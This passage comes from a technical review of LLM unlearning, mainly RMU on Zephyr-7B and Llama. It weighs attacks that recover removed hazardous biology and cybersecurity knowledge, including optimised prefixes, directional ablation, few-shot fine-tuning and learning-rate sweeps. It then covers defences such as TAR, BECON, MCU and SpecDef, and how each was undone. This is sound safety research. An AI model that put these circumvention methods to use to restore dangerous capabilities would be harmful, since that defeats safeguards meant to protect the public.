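But this calculation gives only the prefix's capacity, and the search would also have needed a source for the answers. Łucki and colleagues optimised the prefix on six questions, whose correct letters amount to 12 bits. Nothing in the search favoured strings that encode the answers to the other 1,267. Even if they had tried 24 prefixes on the whole test and reported the best, that choice would have added fewer than 5 bits. The original Zephyr model, which guided the search, can answer many of the test questions correctly, but the search compared the two models only on those six.

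Feng and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, on the biology test itself until it had memorised it, then used this copy and seven of the questions to search for a prefix. Putting the prefix in front of each question raised the ordinary Llama-3.2-1B's score from 39.9% to 53.8%. They see this as evidence that a prefix can inject knowledge of the forget set.

Seven questions can't convey the answers to the rest here either, so a better explanation may be that the prefix made the model better at taking this test. That is still a serious problem for the attack on RMU, because the prefix added 14 points to a model that had nothing to recover from, while the adapted search added 24 points to the RMU model. Łucki and colleagues didn't report what their prefix does to the original Zephyr, and without that control it's hard to know how much of the 24 points is regained biology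 knowledge.

### How the answer depends on the question format

Feng and colleagues compared two ways of scoring the same question. The usual rule picks the most probable letter among A, B, C and D. The alternative leaves out the letters and picks the answer text aᵢ with the highest average log-probability per token,

(1/|aᵢ|) log p(aᵢ | question),

where |aᵢ| is the length of the answer in tokens. This is close to the second test that O'Brien and colleagues built, in which the model never sees the options together. Fine-tuning the unlearned models on WMDP data brought the letter score back to about the original level. The score based on answer text recovered much less, particularly for NPO.

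The difference is larger for the prefix attack. Feng and colleagues confirmed the 53.9% letter score, but found that the text the RMU model wrote was only 26.3% accurate. Doshi and Stickland scored written answers at 66.3% for the original Zephyr and 14.6% for the RMU model. On that scale, the prefix recovered about 23% of the loss, compared with 70% when scored by letter. The two studies may have marked written answers differently, so the 23% figure is approximate.

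The format of the fine-tuning data also affects recovery. Feng and colleagues took an RMU model unlearned on scientific papers and an NPO model unlearned on multiple-choice questions, and fine-tuned each on general biology in both formats. Recovery tended to take fewer examples when the format matched the one used for unlearning. Łucki and colleagues had matched the formats. A failed attack is therefore weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, since the tester may have chosen the wrong format.

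### The adversarial compression ratio

Their last measurement came from research on memorisation. The adversarial compression ratio (ACR) of a text y is

ACR(M, y) = |y| / |x*|,

where |y| is the length of y in tokens and x* is the shortest prompt that makes the model M produce y exactly, always choosing its most probable next token. If a 4-token prompt brings out a 10-token answer, the ratio is 2.5. A high ratio suggests that the model supplied most of the text itself, because the prompt was too short to contain it.

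Feng and colleagues applied this to the original Zephyr-7B and to versions unlearned with RMU and NPO, using the first 100 questions of each part of WMDP. For each question, they searched for a short string to add at the end that would make the model write out the correct answer. The table gives the median ratios. Neither method had targeted chemistry, so the chemistry questions serve as a control.

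| Subject | Original | RMU | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.58 |
| Cybersecurity | 3.00 | 1.83 | 2.75 |
| Chemistry | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.57 to 1.63 |

RMU did better than NPO, making the hazardous answers harder to extract while leaving the median for chemistry unchanged. Feng and colleagues also counted how many answers they could extract with a string of limited length, and this success rate was higher after NPO than with no unlearning. When the correct letter only had to beat the other three, neither RMU nor NPO lowered the success rate much.

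RMU's lead is weaker evidence than it looks, because this search resembles the GCG search that failed in 2024. Like GCG, it adds its tokens after the question, too late to prevent RMU's disruption. A search that struggles to find any working string will return a long one, which gives a low ratio whether or not the model knows the answer. RMU's low ratios are negative results, which Feng and colleagues consider inconclusive, although they say a positive result on a memorisation test strongly suggests that the information is present.

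### Their principles, and how the RMU attacks fare

Feng and colleagues propose two principles for a sound test. "Minimal information injection" means that a test should add as little information to the model as possible. "Downstream task awareness" means that it should cover the ways people will actually use the model, including free writing. They want researchers to set and disclose a fixed information budget for attackers, report results across several question formats, and treat any text the model still has memorised as a failure of unlearning. They describe their own work as demonstrating that the flaws exist on a small number of methods and academic benchmarks.

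Fine-tuning on the forget set satisfies the first principle least well. Li and colleagues' own test, which probably used the whole forget set, is therefore very weak evidence. The five-example version by Łucki and colleagues is much less open to this objection. Feng and colleagues cite its score of 62.4% but wrongly describe the five examples as retain-set text. They came from the forget set. The closest retain-set result is 61.6%, from ten examples.

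As a control, O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data without dual-use biology, then fine-tuned them on the WMDP forget set. These models resisted learning the subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The five excerpts that restored the RMU model's score came to about 5,000 tokens at most, so they can't have taught it the subject.

As a control, the same study fine-tuned models on unrelated Wikipedia articles. The filtered models' scores did not change, so this training supplies no hazardous biology and no useful test practice. But it quickly undid the protection of models treated with circuit breaking, a method that grew out of RMU. The fine-tuning runs were far longer than those in most attacks on RMU, which may be why earlier studies found Wikipedia text less effective.

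In Łucki and colleagues' directional ablation, each direction is an average over about 10,000 questions, so projecting it out can't supply the answer to any one of them. A simple count of capacity would not show this, because the 32 directions contain 4,096 numbers each, enough to store the answer key many times over. The questions had the same four-option format as WMDP, but the effect of the format should mostly cancel because both models received the same prompts. Random directions also had no significant effect in the 2026 study of Llama.

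Of the attacks that leave the weights alone, the optimised prefix is the most doubtful evidence that the knowledge was still there. O'Brien and colleagues found something similar when they optimised a change to the activations on 32 questions and applied it to the whole test. It raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores surprisingly far but did not work when they scored each answer separately. They suspect the models had learned general tricks for multiple-choice questions.

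Fine-tuning on some facts and testing on independent ones, as Deeb and Roger did, is still the best way to tell whether fine-tuning recovers knowledge or re-teaches it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) repeats their test on a further filtered set of WMDP questions. After fine-tuning, RMU models' scores on the left-out facts rose from 26.7% to 49.8% in biology and from 28.7% to 54.6% in cybersecurity.

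### What an ignorant model would score

The recovered share treats the unlearned model's score as the floor, and WMDP scores are usually compared with 25%, the score expected from random guessing. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) explicitly uses 25% in place of the score of a model retrained without the hazardous text, because retraining would be too expensive. It notes that a retrained model would probably score higher.

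O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored 39.9% and 41.2% on the full biology test, against 52.8% for the same kind of model trained on unfiltered data. Three larger models scored between 50% and 55% when they saw only the answer options. Some of that score may reflect knowledge, because a model that knows biology can sometimes recognise a true statement without the question, but it also shows how much the options alone reveal about the answers.

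An RMU model that scores 29.9% is therefore doing worse than ignorance would predict. Part of what an attack recovers may just be the ability to read a question and make a sensible guess. One can allow for this by replacing the unlearned score in the recovered share with a floor of 40%:

share above the floor = (score after attack − 40) / (64.4 − 40).

The table applies this to the biology scores that Łucki and colleagues reported.

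| Attack | RMU | NPO | DPO (refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directional ablation at every layer | 101% | 21% | 44% |
| Fine-tuning on ten general biology examples | 89% | 52% | 70% |
| Optimised prefix | 57% | 25% | 37% |
| Deleting selected weights | 57% | 2% | 43% |

The 40% floor comes from other models, and Zephyr might score higher by guessing. If the floor were 46%, the score from always choosing the longest option, the prefix's share for RMU would fall to 43%. The ablation result would hardly change, because the attacked model scores as well as the original. Guessing therefore can't explain RMU's recovery under ablation or fine-tuning. That conclusion is much less secure for the prefix and for most of the NPO results.

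An attack may restore the right multiple-choice letters but not the ability to explain anything. Łucki and colleagues' prefixes often produced fluent, confident and wrong answers. Another of their experiments offers some evidence about whole sentences. They had the original Zephyr continue the biology questions and measured how improbable its text was under the RMU model. Perplexity was about 1,600 times higher than under the original. When they respelled words in the questions to avoid triggering RMU, it was only about 16 times higher. Respelling therefore made much of the original's text plausible under the RMU model again, though 16 times is still a large difference and plausible text may be incorrect.

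They ran no comparable test on the ablated model, which has the best letter scores. Scoring it on answer text alone would be a useful check, because O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models fall to chance on that format. A high score would be hard to explain unless the model had real knowledge.

### One small model and a noisy subject

Most of the detailed evidence comes from one model, Zephyr-7B, and usually from the RMU version that the Center for AI Safety released. Other groups have attacked RMU versions of Llama models with about 8 billion parameters, where recovery was large but less complete. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* compares 12 unlearning methods on four models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and reports that the same method can change the weights differently in different models. The Zephyr results may therefore not generalise. For example, a direction that is easy to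 remove from Zephyr may be harder to isolate in a much larger model.

Cybersecurity results are weaker still, because unlearning lowered the scores little. In Łucki and colleagues' tests, NPO and DPO lowered them by only 9.9 and 9.1 points, so a one-point change in the score after an attack changes the share of the lost score recovered by about ten percentage points. The standard error of a score on 1,987 questions is about one point. If a model without the knowledge also scores well above 25% on cybersecurity, as it seems to in biology, the range that measures knowledge is even narrower.

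### Is unlearning different from refusal training?

Łucki and colleagues concluded from their attacks that existing unlearning methods "are not different from safety training". They argued that both mostly hide knowledge, since the same kinds of attack work on both, and therefore questioned whether unlearning has any practical advantage over training a model to refuse.

For RMU the evidence supports them and in one respect goes further, since RMU was easier to undo than their refusal-trained DPO model under all four attacks in the table above. The logit lens was the exception, finding answers inside the DPO model but almost none inside the RMU model. But an attacker who can read a model's activations can usually change them too, so resistance to reading alone is a small advantage.

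NPO fits the conclusion less well. Łucki and colleagues write in the same paper that it "shows signs of deep unlearning" and was consistently more robust than RMU or DPO. NPO also lowered MMLU more than RMU did, and this general damage may explain some of its robustness. But DPO lowered MMLU even further and still recovered more than NPO, so damage probably isn't the whole explanation.

"Consistently" is too strong, though. With the questions in Zephyr's chat format, the optimised prefix raised the NPO model to 49.4% and the DPO model to 47.8%. In cybersecurity the two were about equally resistant. Five forget-set examples recovered 74% of the lost accuracy for NPO and 71% for DPO, and deleting weights recovered almost nothing from either. Ablating every layer of the cybersecurity NPO model reduced its MMLU score to 25.6%, about chance. In Feng and colleagues' test of open-ended writing,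 RMU was the more resistant of the two unlearning methods, though that measure may not be reliable for an RMU model.

The MMLU comparison also makes RMU look better than it should. For an RMU version of Llama-3.1-8B, the TRIAGE comparison reports that perplexity did not change on Wikipedia text but rose about a hundredfold on harmless text from the neighbouring subjects. Such concentrated damage barely changes the MMLU average, while NPO's damage is spread more widely and shows up on a broad test. A biology student might well find the NPO model more useful than the RMU model.

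Refusal training with DPO, unlike RMU, gave much weaker protection outside the prompt format used in training. Łucki and colleagues first trained a DPO model only on questions in the chat format, and it scored 28.7% on biology in that format but 46.8% without it. Another version, trained only without the format, scored 61.7% with it, close to the original model. They had to train on a mixture of the two to protect both. The RMU model scored about 30% with or without the chat format, even though it was trained on plain text, probably because RMU reacts to hazardous words in any format.

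That difference matters most to someone who can only send prompts. Łucki and colleagues base their claim that the methods share a weakness on attacks that use a model's internals. They report trying simple paraphrases and translations only on RMU, where these did little, so their evidence doesn't settle whether RMU protects a hosted model better than refusal training does. Against attackers who can download the weights, RMU did no better than refusal training, and NPO's apparent advantage comes mainly from biology scores on one small model.

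## Attempts to make RMU harder to undo (2024 to 2026)

The attacks exposed several weaknesses in RMU, and later researchers mostly tried to fix them one at a time. Some changed the target that RMU steers activations towards. Others trained the model to withstand fine-tuning, or kept hazardous text out of its training data. Few attacked their own fixes as thoroughly as Łucki and colleagues had attacked RMU.

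### Replacing the fixed target

RMU pushes every hazardous token towards the same random vector, which is why directional ablation works so well. In June 2024 Andy Zou, Long Phan and others, several of whom had worked on WMDP, published circuit breaking. Their training method, representation rerouting, drops the random vector. It penalises any similarity that remains between the activation h and the original model's activation h₀ on the same hazardous text:

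forget loss = average over tokens of max(0, cos(h, h₀)).

The loss reaches zero once the two vectors are perpendicular. The developer no longer has to choose a target length, and different tokens can move in different directions.

This should make the disruption harder to estimate and project out, but the loss doesn't require the model to use different directions. If the model adds one junk vector that is perpendicular to h₀ and five times as long, the cosine similarity drops from 1 to 1/√26, or about 0.2. A model can therefore eliminate most of the new loss by adding a single junk vector, as RMU models do.

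Zou and colleagues tested circuit breaking mainly with general jailbreaks, some of which altered the model's activations directly. They measured how often the model complied with harmful requests, so their results can't be compared with WMDP scores. Other groups provided the WMDP evidence. Che and colleagues recovered more knowledge from a Llama model trained with circuit breaking than from one trained with RMU, and O'Brien and colleagues undid circuit breaking by fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles. On this evidence, the new target did not make the knowledge harder to recover.

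### Less damage to neighbouring subjects

As Li and colleagues had found, RMU works poorly when the retain set covers the same subject as the forget set. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*, addressed this with SRMU (Selective Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). They compare the average activations on the two sets and give each of the vector's entries a weight between 0 and 1. In their best version, the weight comes from

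log(1 + v_f / (v_r + ε)),

where v_f and v_r are the entry's average values on the forget and retain sets and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Entries that are much more active on hazardous text get the largest weights. The forget loss then becomes

average over hazardous texts of ‖h − c·(V ⊙ I)‖²,

where I holds the weights, V is a random list of +1s and −1s, and ⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry. Entries with small weights are pushed towards zero, and the rest are pushed further out.

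Chen and colleagues applied each unlearning method to Zephyr-7B, first with Wikitext as the retain set and then with a retain set on the same subject as the forget set.

| Retain set | Method | MMLU | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Original model | 58.5% | 64.7% | 44.8% |
| Wikitext | RMU | 56.9% | 28.8% | 28.0% |
| Wikitext | Adaptive RMU | 55.0% | 25.3% | 26.7% |
| Wikitext | SRMU | 57.1% | 28.5% | 25.8% |
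| Same subject | RMU | 51.9% | 48.5% | 41.1% |
| Same subject | Adaptive RMU | 51.2% | 49.3% | 37.7% |
| Same subject | SRMU | 52.5% | 38.3% | 37.1% |

With Wikitext, SRMU's gain over RMU in biology is too small to distinguish from noise. With same-subject text, SRMU lowers WMDP accuracy about ten points more than RMU does and preserves slightly more general ability, but the model still scores well above chance.

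When Chen and colleagues call SRMU robust, they mean robust to overlap between the two sets. They did not test it against any attack. If they calculate the weights once before training, as their algorithm does, the target is again a single fixed vector for each subject, so directional ablation would have much the same thing to remove as in an ordinary RMU model.

### Changes that fine-tuning reverses last

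*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* offers an explanation for why fine-tuning undoes unlearning so quickly. Activations on the forget set vary mostly along a few directions, the dominant principal components, and very little along thousands of others. Zeguan Xiao and colleagues measured how far unlearning moved Llama-3.1-8B's activations along each component and how much of that movement fine-tuning reversed. Most of the movement was along the dominant components, where fine-tuning often reversed more than 90% of it. The activations moved less along the minor components, and fine-tuning reversed less of that movement.

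They also derived an approximate formula for the recovery. After T steps of fine-tuning, the fraction reversed along component k is about

1 − exp(−a·σₖ²·T),

where σₖ² is the variance of the activations along that component and a is a constant. Take one component with 100 times the variance of another. By the time fine-tuning has reversed 90% of the change along the first, it has reversed only about 2% along the second. The derivation treats the model as approximately linear around its starting weights and assumes that the attacker's text varies along the same main directions as the forget set.

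Their repair, MCU (Minor Component Unlearning), removes the dominant part of the activation before calculating RMU's loss:

forget loss = average over tokens t of ‖P h(t) − c·u‖².

Here P projects out the average activation and the top few principal components, so there is little pressure during training to change anything along them. The researchers combined MCU with CIR, Sondej and Yang's method, which removes common directions from the weight updates. They also applied both to MLP Breaking, a method related to representation rerouting that makes each MLP's output perpendicular to its original output.

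For the attack, they fine-tuned on 80% of the facts and tested on the rest, as Deeb and Roger had done. The table gives biology results for Llama-3.1-8B, which before unlearning scored 64.0% on biology and 65.1% on MMLU. SAM (Sharpness-Aware Minimization) is an older technique for finding weights where small changes have little effect.

| Method | MMLU | Biology before | Biology after | Recovered share |
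|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 45.5% | 26.7% | 49.8% | 62% |
| RMU + MCU | 46.5% | 28.0% | 48.7% | 58% |
| RMU + CIR | 63.7% | 27.9% | 47.6% | 55% |
| RMU + CIR + SAM | 57.2% | 24.2% | 33.0% | 22% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 63.5% | 32.2% | 39.5% | 23% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.5% | 22.8% | 26.4% | 9% |

MCU alone barely helps RMU. In cybersecurity, too, it only lowered the score after the attack from 54.6% to 53.9%. It helps much more when RMU is combined with CIR, lowering the recovered share in biology from 55% to 23%. The researchers say that SAM gives only limited and inconsistent gains, but in this table SAM protects RMU with CIR about as well as MCU does, though it lowers MMLU by six points. The best result came from a method that doesn't use RMU's loss.

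The test sets are also very small. Only 144 biology questions remained after filtering, so the held-out fifth has about 29, and a few questions could account for the smaller differences. The researchers scored each question by the probability the model gave the correct letter, which reduces the noise somewhat. They also chose how many components to remove partly by looking at the score after the attack, which favours their method.

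MCU's developers tested it against an attack designed to defeat it. The attacker has the original model and fine-tunes the unlearned one until its MLP activations match the original's on the known facts. In the developers' tests, this raised MLP Breaking with CIR from 20.5% to 31.8% on the held-out biology facts, but raised the version with MCU only from 23.9% to 28.0%. They did not run this attack on RMU with MCU, which still steers every hazardous token towards one random vector. They evaluated only fine-tuning attacks, so their results don't show whether directional ablation would undo it.

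### Rehearsing the attack during training

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), published in August 2024, treats fine-tuning as something the developer can practise against. Rishub Tamirisa, its first author, and several of his co-authors had also worked on WMDP. During training, TAR repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning run and adjusts the released weights θ so that the attacked model still fails on hazardous text. In outline, it minimises

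λ₁ × (average over simulated attacks A of L_resist(A(θ))) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ),

where A(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, L_resist is high when the attacked model has regained the hazardous knowledge, and L_retain protects ordinary abilities. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two.

TAR trains against simulated attacks on the current model, but a real attacker may train differently from the simulations. Two outside groups have found fine-tuning runs that TAR did not stop. In a 2026 re-test described below, TAR held at the smallest learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights, and failed at all four larger ones. The other test, in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026), used harmful instructions instead of WMDP. The researchers fine-tuned a TAR version of Llama-2-7B on harmful requests and had another model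 flag harmful replies. It flagged 28% of replies at the smallest learning rate and 56% at ten times that rate.

L_retain is also evaluated on the model before the simulated attack. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Not All Change Is Damage* that a model that barely responds to any training would pass this check. It would resist relearning, but it would also fail to learn anything new. As with Che and colleagues' TAR model, the relearning score alone can't distinguish resistance to relearning the removed knowledge from resistance to all training.

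Their own method, UMU (Update-Matched Unlearning), starts from a model that has already gone through RMU or another unlearning method and adds a small trainable correction. In each round, a copy of the model practises relearning the forgotten answers, and the method records the resulting change in the weights, Δ. It then applies the same Δ to the corrected model and to a frozen copy of the unlearned model. Training adjusts the correction to minimise

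L_forget(θ + Δ) + λ × (difference between the predictions of θ + Δ and θ₀ + Δ on the retain set),

averaged over several values of Δ, where θ is the corrected model, θ₀ is the frozen one, and L_forget is the original method's own forget loss. Since both models receive Δ, ordinary learning cancels out of the second term. Finally, the developer tests several saved versions on a short news-classification task and takes this into account when choosing which one to release.

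Li, Tao and colleagues retrained Llama-3.2-3B on a tenth of the forgotten TOFU questions and tested it on the others. They scored each reply by how much of the correct answer it contained.

| Method | Before attack | After attack | News classification after new training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 14.0% | 88.0% | 79.7% |
| RMU + UMU | 13.7% | 52.3% | 84.0% |
| NPO | 18.3% | 18.2% | 83.5% |
| NPO + UMU | 17.7% | 15.1% | 86.1% |

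UMU nearly halves the score that RMU regains, but the repaired RMU model is still much weaker than NPO without repair. On FaithUn, a set of facts about real people, UMU lowered the score after the attack from 52.6% to 15.8%. Reported recovery on WMDP is also lower.

They tested the choice of reference separately, using gradient difference as the unlearning method. When they compared the updated model with a frozen copy that had not received Δ, the score after the attack was about the same (23.9% against 25.0%), but news classification fell from 85.2% to 78.9%. So two defences that score about the same on the forgotten facts can differ in how well the model still learns. They ran this test with only one of their unlearning methods, and their TOFU forget set has just 40 questions.

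UMU's developers did not design an attack specifically against it and left that to future work. Their practice attacks use only LoRA updates, and they tested full fine-tuning attacks on only one model and benchmark. UMU's results, like MCU's, come from the method's own developers.

### Making harmful training slow

Nguyen and colleagues tried another approach, immunization, which shapes the loss around the released weights so that training on hazardous data makes little progress. Earlier work tried to do this by raising the condition number, the ratio of the loss's largest curvature to its smallest. When this ratio is large, a learning rate small enough for the most curved direction is far too small for the flattest. Nguyen and colleagues argued that a large condition number is not enough, because an attacker can still make rapid progress if the loss is steep at the start.

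Their method, BECON, therefore also tries to put the model on a plateau, where the slope of the hazardous loss is small. Let g be the gradient of that loss. One step of length ρ in the steepest downhill direction lowers the loss by approximately

L(θ) − L(θ − ρ·g/‖g‖) ≈ ρ‖g‖.

BECON's plateau term penalises this decrease, giving more weight to the examples whose loss changes most. Two curvature terms use the gradients of small batches to push the smallest estimated curvature down and the largest up. In an experiment on refusal training, the share of harmful replies after fine-tuning on partly harmful data was 23.9% with no defence, 20.1% with the curvature terms, 10.4% with the plateau term and 3.7% with all three terms.

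For unlearning, BECON adds these terms to NPO, so it does not repair RMU. The paper fine-tunes Zephyr-7B on samples from the WMDP biology forget set and reports one minus accuracy, which I have converted to accuracy here.

| Method | Before attack | After three epochs | After relearning on 60 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26% | 51% | 63% |
| NPO + BECON | about 26% | 26% | 36% |

If the original Zephyr scores 64%, plain NPO regained nearly all of its lost score from 60 samples, and the BECON version regained about a quarter. The samples came from the forget set, so some of the gain may be relearning, but this affects both versions.

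The tests on harmful instructions give reason for caution about this result, because BECON protected less well when the attacker's learning rate was higher. BECON's share of harmful replies stayed around 1% at the two smallest rates, but rose to 34% at ten times the smallest rate and 55% at a hundred times, about the same as TAR's 54%. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

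The flat loss around the released weights also resembles the flat gradients that stopped GCG. An attacker who takes larger steps leaves the flat region sooner, which fits the results above. The sweeps over learning rates and training lengths are a harder test than most, but Nguyen and colleagues did not report an attack designed to escape the flat region, and the evidence on WMDP again comes from their own experiments.

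### The re-test with several learning rates

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested these claims most directly, in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. They compared ten earlier defences, most of them on Llama-3.1-8B, by retraining each model on WMDP biology material. They used five learning rates, the largest 30 times the smallest, with three random seeds per rate. For each run they counted the training steps until the model scored above 60% on the biology questions or broke down, defined as a doubling of its perplexity.

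The table shows some of their results. Each cell gives the average number of steps and, in brackets, the final score. Runs that had not reached 60% ended at 510 steps.

| Model | Start | Smallest rate | 5 times | 8 times | 10 times | 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 48.2% | 93 (60.7%) | 30 (65.1%) | 20 (61.8%) | 20 (62.9%) | 10 (60.9%) |
| RMU | 25.9% | 510 (55.8%) | 40 (62.5%) | 33 (62.6%) | 30 (63.4%) | 23 (65.1%) |
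| Representation rerouting | 25.1% | 300 (59.5%) | 33 (60.9%) | 30 (63.9%) | 23 (61.0%) | 23 (64.3%) |
| NPO | 28.2% | 510 (50.6%) | 66 (61.3%) | 46 (61.2%) | 40 (61.6%) | 46 (63.1%) |
| TAR | 29.0% | 510 (30.7%) | 126 (60.9%) | 76 (62.0%) | 66 (63.8%) | 66 (61.8%) |

At the smallest rate, RMU looks fairly robust and TAR looks almost perfect. At all larger rates, every defence in the table fails within 126 steps. A researcher who tested only the smallest rate could have reported that TAR worked, which helps explain how earlier studies could disagree about which method is hardest to undo.

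Unlike most of the attacks on RMU, this experiment measures how much RMU delays an attacker who has suitable training material. It doesn't show how much knowledge RMU left in the weights, because the original Llama model starts at 48.2%, and some of the gain in a model that reaches 60% must come from new learning or better test-taking. Excluding the smallest rate, the RMU model needed only 10 to 13 more steps than the original model to reach 60%. TAR needed 46 to 96 more, which is better but still a short delay for someone who can already fine-tune a model.

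Rosati and colleagues had a defence of their own, SpecDef, and they were unusually thorough in attacking it. Their starting point is a standard result in optimisation. For a well-behaved loss, the best possible method that uses only gradients needs about

√(2L·D²/ε)

steps to get within ε of the minimum, where D is the distance to the solution and L bounds the curvature. Larger curvature means smaller safe steps, so multiplying L by 10,000 multiplies the number of steps by 100. SpecDef raises the curvature by enlarging some of the numbers that determine how strongly a weight matrix stretches its input. It then inserts an extra layer that cancels the stretching, so the model's output does not change.

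They applied SpecDef to a model that had been through ELM unlearning. With a multiplier of 10,000, every attempt to retrain the model broke it, and the biology score ended around 17% to 20%. SpecDef also held against three optimisers designed to cope with high curvature, provided the multiplier was large enough.

They then proved that a knowledgeable attacker can undo this protection. The attacker can split each altered layer into k layers that share the stretching between them, which reduces the largest stretching factor from M to M^(1/k). This adds at most (k − 1) layers for each layer in the model. With M = 10,000, splitting each altered layer into two reduces the factor to 100, and splitting it into four reduces it to 10. In their tests on WMDP biology, the model relearned within a few steps once the attacker had added enough layers.

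Rosati and colleagues' proof covers defences that raise the curvature of the loss through the weights, and they argue that the same limit applies to any defence that only slows training. Nguyen and colleagues cite this limit as consistent with their own analysis, since BECON relies on the plateau as well as on curvature. Rosati and colleagues still think slowing training can help prevent accidental misuse by people who aren't trying to get around the safeguard.

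### Keeping the knowledge out of the training data

All of these methods start with a model that has already learned the hazardous material. O'Brien and colleagues instead removed it from the training data, so their models had no such knowledge to suppress. The filtered models resisted relearning for more than ten times as long as the post-training defences did in their comparison, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities.

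Rosati and colleagues provided an outside check by including one of the filtered models in their re-test. The model started at 40.8% and rose only to 47.6% after 510 steps at ten times the smallest learning rate, but it reached 61.8% after 126 steps at thirty times the smallest rate. They left out the smaller rates because this family of models does not learn effectively at them, even without filtering.

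This is much faster than O'Brien and colleagues' results suggest. Part of the rise could come from cues in the answer options, but larger models scored below 61.8% when given only the options, so the model probably learned the rest from the training material. Filtering therefore did not prevent relearning either, though at the same learning rate the filtered model took more than five times as many steps as the RMU model. Someone attacking the filtered model also has to supply the knowledge, whereas ten excerpts of general biology were enough to restore it in an RMU model.

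Filtering also can't be applied to an already trained model, so a developer who discovers a new hazard later would have to train again. O'Brien and colleagues tested it only on biology, with fairly small models. Cybersecurity would probably be harder, because ordinary programming text and attack code have so much in common. They also found that their filtered models could still use hazardous information placed in the prompt, as a search tool might do, and they recommend combining filtering with other safeguards.
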